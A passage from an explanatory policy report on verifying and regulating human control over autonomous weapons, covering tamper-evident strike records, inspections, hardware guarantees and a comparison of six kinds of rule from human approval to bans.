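5. Months later, when the records no longer help an enemy, the inspectors ask for some of them and check that they still produce the same codes.

Inspectors would not need to examine every attack. If 1 attack in 100 had no human control and they checked 300 at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The records would also show how long the operator looked at the target, so inspectors could detect careless approval as well as missing approval.

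The codes prove that nobody changed a record after the attack, but not that the army recorded every attack or that the operator in the video was controlling that drone. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study ways of cheating. Drones that explode have to send their data back first, and in Ukraine jamming often cuts the link just before impact. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible and political will the main obstacle.

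Investigators can also look for signs of autonomy that are hard for an army to hide. Kallenborn suggests checking whether weapons react faster than people could, and whether a swarm is too large for its likely number of operators to control. Wreckage can also help, as it did at Zaporizhzhia, unless the army has encrypted the software or the drone destroys itself. A drone without a specialised AI chip, for example, probably did not choose its target.

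A tamper-resistant device inside the weapon could go further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes devices that only report what a system does from devices that enforce a rule. An army could switch off a reporting device and then break its promise. An enforcing device would be more reliable, but it might stop a weapon from firing in battle. The Pentagon is unlikely to accept that risk, since it fought Anthropic over a much weaker restriction.

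The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). AMC Insights (2026) explains that states hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful protector, and proposes that unusual data trigger inspections automatically.

A more modest treaty on autonomous weapons could concentrate on what outsiders can observe, such as how long a weapon searches and whether it flies over a city. The nuclear test ban took a similar approach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not tests underground.

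### Six kinds of rule

Requiring a person for each decision is only one way to regulate these systems. The table compares it with five others.

| Rule | Aim it serves best | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person for each decision | Lawfulness and accountability | Staff and time | Jammed links, long lists |
| Limits on tasks and places | Safety and lawfulness | Targets outside the limits escape | People enter the area after launch |
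| Staffing and response duties | Safety | Wages, slower operations | Sudden surges |
| Testing before use | Safety | Delay, repeated after updates | Conditions nobody tested |
| Incident reporting | Accountability, and safety later | Loss of secrecy | Too late for the first victims |
| Bans | Dignity and avoiding escalation | Military capability, perhaps accuracy | States that refuse to join or cheat |

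**Involving a person in each decision** makes most sense where decisions are few, grave and not urgent. The European rule that two people must separately confirm a face match could also be applied to planned strikes on individuals. It would help most if the second person had to use a different source of information.

**Limits on tasks and places** still apply when a system's communications are jammed, and they resemble the conditions that California can impose on a robotaxi fleet. In April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group listed several conditions for weapons, which JURIST reproduces: a defined perimeter, mission settings that the system cannot significantly change, effects that people can anticipate, timely deactivation and a responsible chain of command. Winter wants to add direct human control throughout the operation. That would protect civilians better, but it would rule out any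 weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its communications link.

**Staffing and response duties** are common for robotaxis but rare in proposals for weapons. An army could cap the number of targets each reviewer handles in a day and stop adding targets when the queue grows too long, much as Zoox runs fewer cars when its remote staff are stretched. Armies could also adapt California's rule that companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. Aid organisations already tell armies where hospitals and convoys are, and those messages would have more effect if armies had a fixed deadline for answering them and pausing nearby strikes. Commanders would object that the enemy could abuse such a pause, so the deadline would suit planned strikes better than a battle in progress.

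Green proposes an alternative called institutional oversight, which centres on testing before use. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm. It would also need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will do the job. The public would review the agency's case before the agency could start using the algorithm, and the agency would keep monitoring the results. Armies could adopt nearly all of this, with a parliamentary committee replacing the public where secrecy requires it.

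The tests would have to cover the operator and the machine together, because certifying the software alone produces the gap that Elish describes. They would also have to reflect the place where the system will be used. ARI warns that a model trained on aerial pictures of Houston would perform poorly over Russia or Germany, and might give no sign that it was failing. ARI wants suppliers to disclose such weaknesses before the Pentagon awards a contract. Countries that import weapons can do something similar without a treaty. The Future Society, a research organisation, proposes that African states write testable conditions into their purchase contracts and check them at shared regional centres.

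**Incident reporting** works in civilian transport largely because the investigators are independent. The NTSB published a second-by-second account of the Uber crash, including the company's failures. The US military investigates its own strikes and decides when to release the findings, which can take a long time, as the Minab report shows. The closest military equivalent to the NTSB would be a separate body with access to classified records and a deadline for publishing a summary. Between rival states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests shared, anonymous channels for reporting AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would reveal less than an inspection but would be much easier for rival states to accept.

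Britain makes the company behind a self-driving car responsible for how it drives, so the passenger cannot be blamed for the car's mistakes. A similar military rule would name in advance the commander responsible for a weapon's limits, staffing and deadlines. Operators would remain responsible for what they could actually see and stop.

**Bans** are for uses that would be unacceptable even if the system worked better. Green puts police facial recognition in this group, because a more accurate system would also be a more powerful surveillance tool. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy in weapons outweigh its military benefits, and wants a binding duty to keep meaningful human control. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people would restrict armies less, since most autonomous weapons known to be in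 service attack missiles, radars or vehicles. It would still be hard to enforce, because software that recognises people is not necessarily used to attack them.
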